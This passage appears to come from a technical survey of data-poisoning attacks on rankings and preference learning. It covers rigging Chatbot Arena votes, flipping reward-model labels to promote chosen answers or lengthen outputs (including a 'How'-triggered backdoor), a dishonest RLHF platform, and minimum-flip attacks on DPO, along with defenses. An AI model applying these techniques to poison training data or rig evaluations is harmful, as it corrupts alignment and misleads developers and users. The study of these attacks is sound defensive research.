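The first attacks on rank aggregation aimed only to disrupt the ranking. As Ma, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Manipulation against Rank Aggregation*, recount, the attacker knew all the votes and could insert, delete or flip a limited number of them. Against a least-squares ranker, the attacker replaces the counts $w_{ij}$ with new counts $w'_{ij}$ that the current scores fit as badly as possible:

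$$\max_{w'}\sum_{i\neq j}w'_{ij}\,(1-s_i+s_j)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i\neq j}|w'_{ij}-w_{ij}|\le b,\quad |w'_{ij}-w_{ij}|\le l.$$

The limit $b$ caps the total change, and $l$ keeps any one count from changing conspicuously. A flip lowers one count and raises another, so it uses two units of $b$. A weaker attacker doesn't know the scores $s$ and plans for the worst case. Since the best whole-number solution is hard to find, the attack works with proportions of votes, limits how far these can move, and rounds at the end. The attack lowered the agreement between the true and computed rankings in simulations and on election, crowdsourcing and recommendation data.

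Like the first pass of ALFA, the attack on support vector machines, this objective favors labels that contradict the current scores. It doesn't account for how the new votes will change those scores, and it gives the attacker no control over who ranks first.

The 2022 attack by Ma and colleagues puts a chosen item first. The attacker begins by deciding what the final scores should be, keeping the original score values but reassigning them so that the chosen item gets the highest and the others stay in their old order. HodgeRank's scores satisfy one equation for each item:

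$$\sum_{j\neq i}(w_{ij}-w_{ji})=\sum_{j\neq i}(w_{ij}+w_{ji})(s_i-s_j).$$

Ma and colleagues add a small extra term that makes the solution unique. A ranker uses these equations to compute scores from known votes, but the attacker fixes the scores and solves for the votes. This is much easier than attacking an SVM, because the equations are linear in the vote counts once the scores are fixed, and the attacker doesn't have to search through combinations of flips. Many sets of votes satisfy the equations, so the attacker chooses the one closest to the real votes in squared distance.

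Ma and colleagues describe a successful attack as a fixed point, an input that a procedure returns unchanged. The procedure here has two steps. The first turns the attacker's desired scores into forged votes, and the second turns those votes into a ranking. The attack succeeds if the two steps together return the desired scores. They prove that it succeeds against HodgeRank when the attacker can see and alter all the votes.

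However, minimizing squared distance doesn't minimize the number of flips. Suppose an attacker who can only flip labels wants to swap the scores of A and B in the example. The least-squares answer is 1⅓ flips between A and B, ⅔ from A to C, and ⅔ from C to B, for a total of 2⅔ even before rounding. Two flips between A and B would be enough.

For Rank Centrality, the attacker builds a random walk that spends the desired share of time at each item, then works out votes that would produce it. Many walks have the same long-run shares, so Ma and colleagues choose ones that limit the worst-case error from votes the attacker cannot see. One version uses reversible walks, in which traffic between any two items is equal in both directions, and the other uses irreversible ones.

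The attacks were tested in 50 trials, each with different simulated votes among ten items. The goal was to lift the runner-up to first place. The attacks did this reliably and left the rest of the order almost as planned. Choosing the same number of changes at random, by agreement with the target order alone, or from Bradley–Terry probabilities was less reliable. The attacks also worked when part of the data was hidden from the attacker, except that the irreversible version against Rank Centrality failed when the attacker knew only the order of the items and not their scores.

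These simulations show that an attacker can control the ranking, but not that a few changes are enough to do it. Ma and colleagues set no limit on the number of changes and leave attacks with a limited budget as an open problem. The runner-up is also usually the easiest item to promote.

An attacker may also be unable to make these changes. In the 2024 paper, Ma and colleagues criticize their own earlier approach for this reason, because nobody can change the result of a finished match or a ballot already cast. They instead consider attackers who insert false votes during collection. The criticism is fair for sports and elections but applies less well to preference data, where a labeling vendor may hold a complete batch of labels before the developer sees any of them.

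### When the true ranking survives corruption

In *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions*, Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) began the study of robust ranking under the Bradley–Terry model. They examine how much of the data can be corrupted while the true scores remain identifiable, and propose an algorithm that removes corrupted comparisons before computing the ranking.

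Such guarantees depend on the comparison graph. Suppose every pair has enough honest votes to reveal its true score gap, but an attacker can rewrite all the votes on some pairs. If the items are split into two groups and every score in one group is raised by the same amount, only the gaps between items in different groups change. An attacker who rewrites half of those pairs to match the raised scores makes the votes fit the false scores and the true ones equally well, so no method can tell which are right. If the attacker controls fewer than half of the pairs between the two groups for every possible split, the true scores match the votes on more pairs than any alternative does.

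An item with only three opponents is therefore vulnerable once the attacker controls its results against two of them, even if the rest of the data is clean. An item with 100 opponents is much safer. The overall poison rate is a poor measure of this risk because the attacker can concentrate on one weakly connected item. Even when the condition holds, finding the true scores may require an impractically long search, so efficient algorithms need further assumptions about the graph and the corruption. Ma and colleagues point out that guarantees based on such assumptions don't protect against an attacker who violates them.

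A different approach limits the number of dishonest voters. These Byzantine voters, a term from distributed computing, may know everything, coordinate and vote however they like. Ordinary Rank Centrality is not robust to them. Suppose honest voters prefer A to B 52 percent of the time, and 10 percent of all voters are Byzantine and always choose B. A's share falls to 0.9 × 52, or 46.8 percent, which puts B ahead. Collecting more votes from the same population makes this wrong result look more certain.

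Variants of Rank Centrality designed for Byzantine voters look for groups of voters whose answers distort the scores, and they can recover a reliable ranking as long as honest voters outnumber Byzantine ones. No method can do better in general, because if the two groups are equal in size, the Byzantine voters can behave exactly like an honest population with the opposite preferences.

These methods need a record of who cast each vote, and because they count accounts rather than people, they also need each account to belong to a different person. A labeling firm with identified contractors could meet both conditions, but a public website where one person can open hundreds of accounts probably couldn't.

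### Rigging a leaderboard of language models

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models using visitors' votes, and its rankings have considerable commercial value for AI companies. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then computes Bradley–Terry scores from all the votes. A dishonest visitor adds comparisons instead of flipping existing labels, but both affect the scores in the same way.

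The obvious attack is to vote for a particular model whenever it appears. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that this is slow, because the site has more than 190 models and a given one appears in only about 1 percent of comparisons. They cite an estimate by Yangsibo Huang and others that raising a model by one place this way takes over 10,000 interactions if it is ranked low and over 20,000 if it is ranked high.

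Min and colleagues' alternative, omnipresent rigging, uses every comparison. The attacker calculates how each possible vote would change the gap between the favored model and the one just above it, then casts the most helpful vote. This requires the full voting history. A second version needs only the public scores and estimates a vote's effect with the Elo formula, which updates the scores of the two compared models after each result.

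They tested both versions on a copy of the leaderboard with about 1.7 million historical votes for 129 models. With 20,000 rigged votes, a little over 1 percent of the total, omnipresent rigging raised models about ten places on average, while voting only when the favored model appeared raised them four. A few hundred votes improved some rankings. In another test, the favored model rose five or six places without appearing in any new comparison, much as B did in the three-item example.

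These gains are less dramatic than they sound, because in several of the tests the favored model started in 92nd place, where many models have similar scores and a small change in score can move a model past several others. The experiments don't show that the same number of votes would put a model first.

The attacker also has to know which models wrote the two answers. Voters could recognize a model by a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in its text, or train a classifier to detect its style. Min and colleagues trained a small language model to tell 25 models apart, using each one's answers to 4,000 prompts. It identified the right model 79 percent of the time on new prompts. It did better on answers from the real Chatbot Arena, identifying 161 of 180 answers to new prompts, though these came from only three models. Omnipresent rigging still gained four to six places when the attacker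 could not identify the models in half of the comparisons.

Chatbot Arena already looked for bots and unusual voting patterns, removed duplicate prompts, and discarded votes if an answer revealed the model's name. Min and colleagues told the site about the threat in September 2024 and tested several further defenses on their copy:

- Suspending accounts that repeat the same vote many times in a row removed about 80 percent of the gain from an attacker who abstains whenever the favored model is absent. An attacker can avoid this by varying those votes.
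- A statistical test that compares each account with normal voting caught the version of omnipresent rigging that uses the full history. When the attacker cast about 20 percent of votes normally, detection fell to 20 percent, while the gain in rank shrank by less than 15 percent. The version using public scores was hard to detect even without this trick.
- Discarding votes for a model that had less than a 30 percent chance of winning still left the attacker with a gain of six or seven places.

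The last defense can discard honest votes. In the three-item example, it would remove the 28 votes for C over B, all of which may be sincere. It would also make strong models look stronger than they are, since only their losses to weak opponents would disappear.

### How few votes decide first place

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how many existing votes someone would have to delete to change the top-ranked model. A ranking that depends on a few votes is fragile even without an attacker. Their method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes, and recomputes all the scores to check that the order has changed. It can miss smaller sets of votes whose removal would also change the order, so its counts are upper limits on the minimum number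 needed.

| Source of votes | Deletions that changed first place | Total votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, deleting two votes moved one version of GPT-4 from second place to first, ahead of another version. In both votes it had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Such upsets matter so much because of how the Bradley–Terry formula scores models. If a model had probability $p$ of winning a comparison it lost, deleting that loss raises its actual wins minus its predicted wins by $p$, while flipping the loss into a win raises this difference by 1. Deletion has half the effect of a flip for a close match, but almost the same effect for a surprising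 defeat. Flipping the same two votes would therefore also have changed the leader.

Votes chosen for their effect are again far more powerful than careless ones. Huang and colleagues cite an analysis by Zhao and others in which replacing 10 percent of votes with random answers moved two models by up to five places. But the comparison somewhat overstates the attacker's power, because the two GPT-4 versions were almost tied. Swapping them is little evidence of whether anyone could push a mediocre model to the top.

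MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions, gave much more stable rankings than the other sources. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert annotators and better questions are the reason. That may be right, but MT-bench also compares only six models, and the same study finds that rankings are harder to change when the scores are further apart. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the stability comes from the quality of the votes and how much from the size of the gaps between scores.

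## Flips that raise or lower chosen answers in a reward model

An attacker who wants a reward model to favor a particular answer must choose which labels to flip from perhaps tens of thousands. As on Chatbot Arena, the best choice depends on how each label fits with all the others. Wu and colleagues, and a second team with some of the same members, devised the first attacks of this kind on language models in 2023 and 2024.

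### The influence of a flip

The influence of a set of flips is the change it makes in the attacker's goal once the developer has retrained the model:

$$I(S)=G\big(\hat\phi(D^{S})\big)-G\big(\hat\phi(D)\big).$$

Here $D$ is the original dataset, $D^S$ is $D$ with the labels in the set $S$ flipped, and $\hat\phi$ gives the reward model's parameters after training. $G$ measures the attacker's goal, such as the score of one answer minus the average score of the others.

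Computing this exactly takes a full training run for every set of flips, so researchers estimate it. Since flipping the label of pair $i$ adds the margin $m_i$ between its two scores to the loss, it adds $g_i=\nabla m_i$, the gradient of that margin, to the gradient of the loss. In a linear reward model, $g_i$ is simply the feature difference between the two answers. The parameters then settle at a new minimum, which for a small change lies about $-H^{-1}g_i$ away. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, which describes how strongly the whole dataset holds the parameters in place. This gives

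$$I(\{i\})\approx-\nabla G^{\top}H^{-1}g_i.$$

Reading one pair is not enough to judge a flip's influence, because only $g_i$ comes from the pair itself. The Hessian depends on every pair in the dataset, and $\nabla G$ depends on the attacker's goal. For example, if 7 of 10 annotators prefer answer A to answer B, flipping one vote for A cuts the fitted score gap by 0.44. If 70 of 100 annotators prefer A, the gap starts at the same value, but one such flip cuts it by only 0.05.

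Adding up the influences of single flips can also give a wrong estimate of their combined effect. If 99 of 100 annotators prefer A, the fitted gap is 4.6, and the formula predicts that each flip will cut it by about 1. Five flips should then produce a tie, but it actually takes 49, because each flip makes the vote closer and the next flip less effective. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) describes how the standard estimate extrapolates linearly from a tiny change in each example's weight and treats a group's effect as the sum of its members' effects.

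Interactions can also make a group stronger than the sum of its parts. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, studied which training examples someone should delete to change a prediction most. They proved that picking the examples with the largest separate influences can fail even in linear regression. If a dataset contains $c$ identical copies of an example, deleting all of them has

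$$\frac{c(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of deleting one, where $h$ measures how much the fit depends on each copy. With four copies and $h=0.2$, the ratio is 16, not 4. Two deletions can also partly cancel, so that together they do less than one of them alone.

This result carries over only partly to flips. Unlike a deleted example, a flipped one still constrains the model, but in a different direction. In ordinary linear regression, the effects of label changes therefore add up exactly. In a linear reward model, only the gradient changes $g_i$ add up exactly, and in a neural network even $g_i$ shifts as the features change during training. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, label flipping is harder to analyze than adding poisoned data partly because a single flip's effect on the policy is hard to predict.

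Flipping labels without regard to their influence on the reward model has little effect. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers flipped random labels in HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, and trained two reward models on the result. They had to flip 16 percent of the labels to halve the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers in a model with 86 million parameters, and 33 percent in one with 2 billion.

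### Raising or lowering a target

Wu and colleagues' attacker has a set of targets $C$, which can be answers, products or robot movements. In a promotion attack, the attacker wants the trained reward model to score the targets above as many other outcomes as possible:

$$\max\;\sum_{c\in C}\Pr_{z\sim P}\big[r_\phi(c)\ge r_\phi(z)\big],$$

where $z$ is another outcome, drawn from a distribution $P$ of future comparisons. A demotion attack minimizes the same quantity. The attacker doesn't know $P$, so the attack uses outcomes from the training data as a stand-in. Wu and colleagues proved that this works nearly as well if the sample is large enough for the complexity of the reward model.

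Their gradient-based attack on this objective has four steps:

1. Replace the objective, which jumps whenever two scores cross, with a smooth one: the total score of the targets minus the average score of other outcomes, multiplied by the number of targets.
2. Relax the labels. Instead of insisting that each label either flips or stays the same, allow it to change by a fraction $\delta_i$.
3. Calculate how the smooth objective would respond to a small change in each $\delta_i$, and adjust the fractions accordingly.
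4. Project the result back onto the attack budget $B$ by flipping the $B$ labels with the largest fractions and restoring the rest.

The third step is difficult because the labels affect the objective only through training. Wu and colleagues use the fact that training ends where the gradient of the loss $L$ is zero. If the labels change slightly, the parameters must move just enough to bring the gradient back to zero, which gives the implicit derivative

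$$\frac{d\phi}{d\delta}=-H^{-1}\,\frac{d\,\nabla_\phi L}{d\delta}.$$

For a preference label, the last factor equals $g_i$ up to sign, so the attack ranks pairs by the influence estimate above. The attacker doesn't know the starting values of the developer's network, so the attack repeats the calculation from several random starts and averages the fractions before choosing which labels to flip.

The Hessian has one row and one column for every parameter, so for a model with 7 billion parameters it has about $5\times10^{19}$ entries. Wu and colleagues tried a standard method that avoids inverting the Hessian, but a single attack on a reward model for Atari games took about 12 hours. Compressing each game image to 20 numbers and attacking a small substitute network gave better results.

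Their alternative, rank-by-distance, takes less computation and needs no Hessian. For a promotion attack, it finds the $B$ pairs whose losing answer is nearest the target and flips their labels, so that answers resembling the target win. For a demotion attack, it flips the pairs whose winning answer is nearest the target. Distance can be measured between raw inputs, between scores from a clean reward model, or between embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a network represents its inputs. The rule does not use the other answer in each pair or the rest of the dataset. It relies on the model giving similar answers similar scores.

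### Results in four domains

Wu and colleagues tested both attacks on robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, Atari games and Amazon product reviews. In the fourth domain, language model safety, they tested only the distance rule, because the model was too large for the gradient method. They mostly picked difficult targets, promoting the outcome that a clean reward model scored lowest or demoting the one it scored highest. The table shows the best result for promoting a single target.

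| Reward model | Labels flipped | Success | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model safety (LLaMA-7B) | 0.3% | 100% | Distance (the only one tried) |
| MuJoCo, Hopper robot | 5% | Over 60% | Gradient |
| MuJoCo, Hopper robot | 10% | About 90% | Gradient |
| MuJoCo, Reacher and Walker2D robots | 10% | Just over 50% | Gradient |
| Atari games | 5% | Nearly 50% | About equal |
| Amazon reviews, neural network | 1% | 60–70% | Distance |
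| Amazon reviews, neural network | 5% | 100% | Distance |
| Amazon reviews, linear model | 10% | 100% | Gradient |

Demotion was somewhat easier in MuJoCo. For the Hopper robot, flipping 1 percent of the labels (about a dozen) demoted the target almost every time. Accuracy on ordinary test comparisons fell only slightly in all four domains, so a developer who checked it would probably not have noticed the attack.

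In the Amazon tests, the gradient method did better than the distance rule against the linear model but worse against the neural network. This reverses the pattern from ALFA, the attack on support vector machines, where anticipating the learner's response helped mainly against flexible models. A likely reason is that the influence estimate is fairly accurate for a linear reward model but poor for a neural network, whose features shift during training.

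In their language model experiment, Wu and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, as a reward model on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a public set of 30,000 questions with two answers each and a label for the less harmful one. Flipping about 90 labels was enough to promote or demote the target answer completely. They then used poisoned reward models to train a policy with reinforcement learning. The target in this test was a randomly picked answer that the policy chose less than 1 percent of the time without an attack. With 1, 3 and 5 percent of labels flipped, the policy chose it 93, 93.5 and 99 percent of the time.

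Wu and colleagues attribute this vulnerability mainly to repetition in the dataset. Its comparisons draw on a limited set of prompts and answers, so many answers are identical or nearly identical to the target. An attacker who flips the pairs containing those answers may reverse a large share of the labels that bear on the target, even though those pairs are a tiny share of the dataset. Flipping the same 0.3 percent might achieve much less in a dataset of varied prompts with fresh answers.

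Another reason for caution is that Wu and colleagues ran the language model experiments only once because of the computing required, compared with five runs in the other domains. Their reinforcement learning test also had only one target. They did not report that test at 0.3 percent, so the well-known result at that rate describes the reward model's scores, not a chatbot's behavior. The other three domains don't make up for these limits because none used direct human comparisons. In the control tasks, a trajectory won if it earned more reward in the simulator, and the Amazon comparisons came from customers' ratings.

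It is also unclear who could carry out the attack. Wu and colleagues note that only 70 annotators labeled the full dataset from which the 30,000 pairs come, so four dishonest ones could control nearly 6 percent of it. But they would not get to choose which pairs they labeled. If the developer had divided the 30,000 pairs evenly and at random, each annotator would have received about 430 of them, including only one or two of the 90 nearest the target. An attacker with partial access would have to settle for less useful flips. In the MuJoCo and Atari tests, success fell fairly slowly as the attacker saw less of the data, but Wu and colleagues did not repeat this check on the language model. A labeling vendor or someone who tampers with a public dataset would not face this limit on access.

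Later work has weakened the study's conclusion that gradient-based selection is impractical for language models. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each preference pair influenced a reward model built on Llama-3-8B. They trained only a small set of added parameters, replaced the inverse Hessian with an approximation that needs less computation, and compressed each pair's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 pairs, the compression took about 11 hours and the influence calculation 92 seconds. They built the method to find bad labels, but an attacker could use the same scores to choose which labels to flip. It is an open question whether those flips would be more effective than the ones the distance rule selects.

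### Longer answers without more harm

Wu and colleagues' attack raises or lowers particular answers, while RankPoison, introduced in *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), tries to make everything the model writes longer. Longer answers cost more because commercial services usually charge by the token (a word or piece of a word). The attacker also needs the model to remain about as safe as before, since a developer would quickly notice harmful answers.

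RankPoison selects labels in three steps:

1. It keeps only pairs in which the losing answer is longer than the winning one. Flipping any of these rewards length.
2. It scores both answers with a clean reward model and keeps the pairs with the smallest gap between the scores, up to a quarter of the training set.
3. From these it flips the pairs with the largest difference in length, until it has used up the attack budget.

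Wang and colleagues applied this attack to about 330,000 harmlessness comparisons from the PKU-SafeRLHF collection, trained a reward model based on LLaMA-7B and then ran PPO. With a budget of 5 percent, they could flip about 16,500 labels. For comparison, they flipped the same number of labels at random among the pairs that passed the first step. They also ran the attack without the second step.

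| | Mean length (tokens) | Answers longer than the clean model's | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 63 | – | 7.4% |
| Random flips among candidates | 74 | 57% | 13.7% |
| RankPoison | 86 | 73% | 9.9% |
| RankPoison without the filter | 116 | 82% | 16.7% |

As the last two rows show, the attack without the filter added 53 tokens to the average answer and more than doubled the share of harmful answers. The filter reduced the added length to 23 tokens and the increase in the harmful share to 2.5 percentage points. It therefore removed more than half of the extra length but preserved most of the model's safety.

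Some long answers are more useful to this attacker than others. In a harmlessness dataset, a long losing answer may be a detailed reply to a dangerous request, paired with a brief refusal. Flipping that label rewards length, but it also rewards helping with the request. A clean reward model would score the two answers far apart, so the filter would discard the pair. The surviving pairs have answers that the model scores as about equally safe, such as a short refusal and a rambling one. In a linear reward model, a small score gap means that the two answers differ mostly in features the model doesn't yet use for scoring. A flip can therefore make the model reward length without reversing much of what it has learned about safety.

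RankPoison made the reward model roughly indifferent to length, but didn't teach it to prefer long answers. After training on clean labels, the model had a mild preference for short answers, scoring the longer one higher in 41.5 percent of test pairs. RankPoison raised this to 50.2 percent, which was enough for PPO to produce answers more than a third longer. A developer could easily overlook this change in the reward model, because its accuracy at picking the safer answer fell only from 69.9 to 69.0 percent.

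However, a stronger effect on the reward model doesn't always produce a stronger effect on the policy. When Wang and colleagues varied how long they trained the reward model, the version that most often favored long answers led to the shortest answers after PPO. Longer PPO training strengthened the attack. Someone who measures only the reward model could therefore overestimate or underestimate an attack's effect on the policy.

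RankPoison also fails when too few labels are flipped. With 1 percent of labels flipped, neither RankPoison nor random flipping made even half of the answers longer than the clean model's, and Wang and colleagues put the smallest effective rate at about 3 percent. That is ten times the rate in the single-target test, which used data from the same collection. The rates probably differ because changing one answer's score requires flipping only the few pairs that resemble it, while creating a general preference for length requires enough flips to outweigh evidence from the whole dataset.

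The filter needs a clean reward model, which an attacker may not have. Wang and colleagues replaced it with BeaverDam-7B, a public model that detects harmful text, and got even better results, with 91 tokens and 8.3 percent harmful answers. But they also used BeaverDam-7B to measure how many answers were harmful. Because the attack had selected pairs that BeaverDam-7B rated as similarly harmful, the 8.3 percent figure may be too low. This version did worse on the reward model's accuracy at picking the safer answer, which was 65.4 percent.

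Wang and colleagues tried several variations:

- With LLaMA-13B, RankPoison raised the mean length from 68 to 85 tokens, and harmful answers rose only from 4.7 to 5.4 percent.
- On the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, it raised the mean length from 42 to 55 tokens without adding harmful answers. Random flips had almost no effect on length there.
- With OPT-6.7B, another open model from Meta, it raised the mean length only from 55 to 61 tokens.
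- When they selected pairs by exclamation marks instead of length, the share of answers containing them went from 1.7 to 76.3 percent.

A triggered version of RankPoison flips only pairs whose prompt contains the word "How". Ordinary questions already contain the word, so the attacker doesn't need to insert any text. The backdoor also affected questions without the trigger. Answers to questions with the trigger grew by about 16 tokens on average, but answers to other questions also grew by 9. The share of harmful answers to those other questions rose from 8.5 to 14.3 percent, which is the kind of side effect the filter is meant to prevent.

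### Later tests of the length attack

In 2025, a separate group, Kusaka and colleagues, reproduced RankPoison's basic effect. They flipped 5 percent of labels but trained the models with DPO instead of a reward-model pipeline. They used Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, and two sizes of Llama 2. On PKU-SafeRLHF data, answers became 25 to 44 percent longer on average, similar to the 36 percent increase in the original experiment. On HH-RLHF, the increase ranged from 55 to 163 percent.

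The largest figures are uncertain because Kusaka and colleagues averaged percentage increases across prompts, so a few prompts with very short original answers can strongly affect the result. The 163 percent increase has a standard error of 55 points. Their main comparison measured length, not harmfulness, so it is evidence that these flips lengthen answers but not that the filter keeps a DPO model safe. They also showed that an attacker could drop 8 to 30 percent of RankPoison's flips and still lengthen answers. For DPO, an attacker can select pairs without a reward model by using the scores that the policy implies.

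Flips that favor longer answers can also be detected to some extent. Min, Lee and colleagues took 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and flipped 6.56 percent of the labels, or about 980, to favor the longer answer. They then estimated how much each pair harmed the reward model's performance on a separate set of comparisons where the preferred answer was concise and helpful. A randomly chosen flipped pair had a higher estimated harm than a randomly chosen unflipped pair about 80 percent of the time. With simpler detection methods, the figure was about 60 percent.

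This result is useful to a developer who already suspects a bias toward length, because the method needs comparisons that show the opposite preference. As few as 50 were enough. When Min, Lee and colleagues took the comparisons from a different dataset, the figure fell to 62 percent. They didn't test RankPoison's filtered flips, which could be harder or easier to find.

The same method flagged many labels that nobody had tampered with. In the original HH-RLHF data, human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random ones. An attacker who promotes longer answers therefore adds to a bias that some honest annotators probably already have.

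### A training platform that flips labels on one topic

An attacker who had no part in collecting the labels can still flip them. Many developers train models with ready-made software or online platforms, and *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) examines what a dishonest platform could do. The user uploads a correct preference dataset. A classifier hidden in the platform looks for pairs on a topic the attacker cares about, and the platform flips some or all of their labels before training the reward model. If the classifier finds no such pairs, the platform trains the model normally, so users with other projects see nothing wrong.

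This gives the attacker access to every pair, which a single annotator lacks. Checking the data also won't reveal the attack, because the user's own copy remains correct.

In the experiment, the user wanted a model that produced less hate speech. Entezami and Naseh assembled 6,192 pairs from HH-RLHF, including 1,548 that their classifier had marked as related to hate speech. They flipped random subsets of those pairs and trained two small reward models, based on DistilBERT and GPT-2. The table shows how often each model picked the preferred answer in ordinary test comparisons.

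| Topic pairs flipped | Labels flipped | Share of all pairs | DistilBERT accuracy | GPT-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 65.7% | 66.7% |
| 25% | 387 | 6.3% | 63.7% | 65.6% |
| 50% | 774 | 12.5% | 62.7% | 66.0% |
| 75% | 1,161 | 18.8% | 59.9% | 63.0% |
| All | 1,548 | 25% | 59.1% | 63.4% |

With a quarter of all labels reversed, the GPT-2 model's accuracy fell by only about three percentage points. A user who saw 63 percent accuracy and had no clean model for comparison would have little reason to suspect poisoning. However, the poisoned reward models generally gave higher scores than the clean models did to 1,284 texts related to hate speech.

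Entezami and Naseh then used PPO to train GPT-2 models with between 117 and 762 million parameters. They scored the models' answers with a clean reward model, and models trained on flipped labels mostly received lower scores. The distribution of scores moved noticeably even when the platform had flipped only a quarter of the topic pairs. But the shift was irregular across models, and more flips didn't always produce a larger shift. The largest model trained on fully flipped topic labels mostly wrote answers with scores near zero, which Entezami and Naseh interpret as lower quality.

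This is weaker evidence of changed behavior than it may appear. The clean reward model that graded the answers was right only about two thirds of the time, and nobody counted how many answers contained hate speech. The models were very small, even for 2025. The poison rates, from 6 to 25 percent, were far above those in Wu and colleagues' language model test, partly because the platform flipped topic pairs at random instead of choosing the most influential ones.

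Besides flipping labels, a dishonest platform could replace the reward model, add its own training examples or return a different policy. Flipping would appeal to it mainly because the user gets back a model that trained normally on familiar text. A user could test for flipping by training a second reward model on the same data with other software and comparing the two models' scores on the sensitive topic. If the platform flipped labels, those scores should differ much more than the models' overall accuracy does.

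## The smallest set of flips that reaches a target policy

RankPoison takes a fixed number of flips and uses them to lengthen answers as much as it can. An attacker can instead choose a target policy and look for the fewest flips that would produce it. Chenye Yang, Weiyu Xu and Lifeng Lai studied this minimum-flip problem for DPO in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*. Kusaka and colleagues studied it for the reward-model pipeline, then tested their method on language models trained with DPO. Both groups get exact results by assuming the model's features stay fixed during training, which is not true of most language models.

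### What counts as reaching the target

Yang, Xu and Lai write the problem as

$$\min_S |S|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \big\|\pi_{\hat\theta(D^S)}-\pi^\dagger\big\|_1\le\varepsilon_\pi.$$

Here $\hat\theta(D^S)$ denotes the parameters learned from the dataset with the labels in $S$ flipped, and $\pi^\dagger$ is the target policy. The constraint requires the differences between the trained and target policies' answer probabilities to sum to no more than a tolerance $\varepsilon_\pi$.

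Kusaka and colleagues require every reward model that minimizes the training loss to lead to exactly the target policy, though the models' scores can differ by a constant for each prompt. They also measure the size of an attack differently, as the total change in label probabilities. Lowering the chance that a label favors answer A from 1 to 0.7 counts as 0.3 of a flip.

Either definition can overstate how many flips a real attacker needs. Someone who wants longer answers doesn't care which of many long-winded policies results, and one of them may take far fewer flips than the policy they named as the target.

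### The constant effect of a flip

As in a reward model, a flip under DPO adds $g_i$, the gradient of the pair's margin $m_i$, to the gradient of the loss. Yang, Xu and Lai showed that $g_i$ never changes during training for a log-linear policy, which has the form

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\theta\cdot\psi(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{\theta\cdot\psi(x,y')}}.$$

Here $\psi(x,y)$ is a fixed list of $d$ features and $\theta$ a list of weights. Suppose the reference policy has the same form, with weights $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$. In DPO, the margin compares the log-probabilities of two answers to the same prompt. The denominator is the same for both answers and cancels, which leaves

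$$m_i(\theta)=\beta\,(\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})\cdot\Delta_i,\qquad \Delta_i=\psi(x_i,y_{w,i})-\psi(x_i,y_{l,i}).$$

The vector $\Delta_i$ is the feature difference between the labeled winner and loser. Since the margin is linear in $\theta$, its gradient is simply

$$g_i=\beta\Delta_i,$$

whatever the current weights are.

Flipping a label changes the pair's contribution to the gradient by $\beta\Delta_i$, however confident the model is. The contribution is $-\beta\sigma(-m_i)\Delta_i$ before the flip and $\beta\sigma(m_i)\Delta_i$ after it, and the difference is constant because $\sigma(m_i)$ and $\sigma(-m_i)$ add up to 1. A label affects training more when the model disagrees with it, so if the model gives the labeled winner a 90 percent chance, the coefficient on $\beta\Delta_i$ goes from $-0.1$ to $0.9$. If the model is undecided, the coefficient goes from $-0.5$ to $0.5$, which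 is also a change of 1.

An attacker can therefore calculate the effect of every possible flip before training starts. (A defender can do the same, and some trimming defenses rely on this.) Let $L(\theta)$ be the DPO loss summed over the clean dataset, plus a small penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2$. This loss has a single minimum, where its gradient is zero. To move the minimum to the target weights $\theta^\dagger$, the flips must cancel the clean gradient there:

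$$\sum_{i\in S}g_i=t,\qquad t=-\nabla L(\theta^\dagger).$$

The attacker computes the vector $t$ once and then looks for a set of flips whose shifts add up to it. This search no longer involves the trained model, so it avoids the repeated retraining that attacks on support vector machines required.

The sum can miss $t$ slightly. If it misses by at most $\varepsilon$, the trained weights end up within $\varepsilon/\kappa$ of the target, where $\kappa$ is the smallest curvature of the loss, so the same miss can cause a larger error when the loss is flatter. To relate weights to policies, Yang, Xu and Lai use a lemma that Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) proved in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, which studies how many pairs an attacker would have to add. The lemma guarantees that the policies differ by at most $\varepsilon_\pi$ if the weights differ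 by at most $\varepsilon_\pi/(2\sqrt d)$. With 384 features and a tolerance of 0.1, the lemma requires the weights to agree to within about 0.0026, though a much worse match might still give nearly the same policy.

### Two flips that replace six

A model with one feature shows why the choice of pairs to flip matters. Suppose the feature is length, in hundreds of words, and the dataset has 80 pairs. In 60 pairs the answers differ in length by 1, and annotators preferred the longer answer in 36 of them. In the other 20 pairs the answers differ by 3, and annotators preferred the longer answer in 14.

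Take $\beta=1$ and $\lambda=0$, and let $w$ be the weight that training gives to length. Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$60\,\sigma(w)+60\,\sigma(3w)=36\times1+14\times3=78,$$

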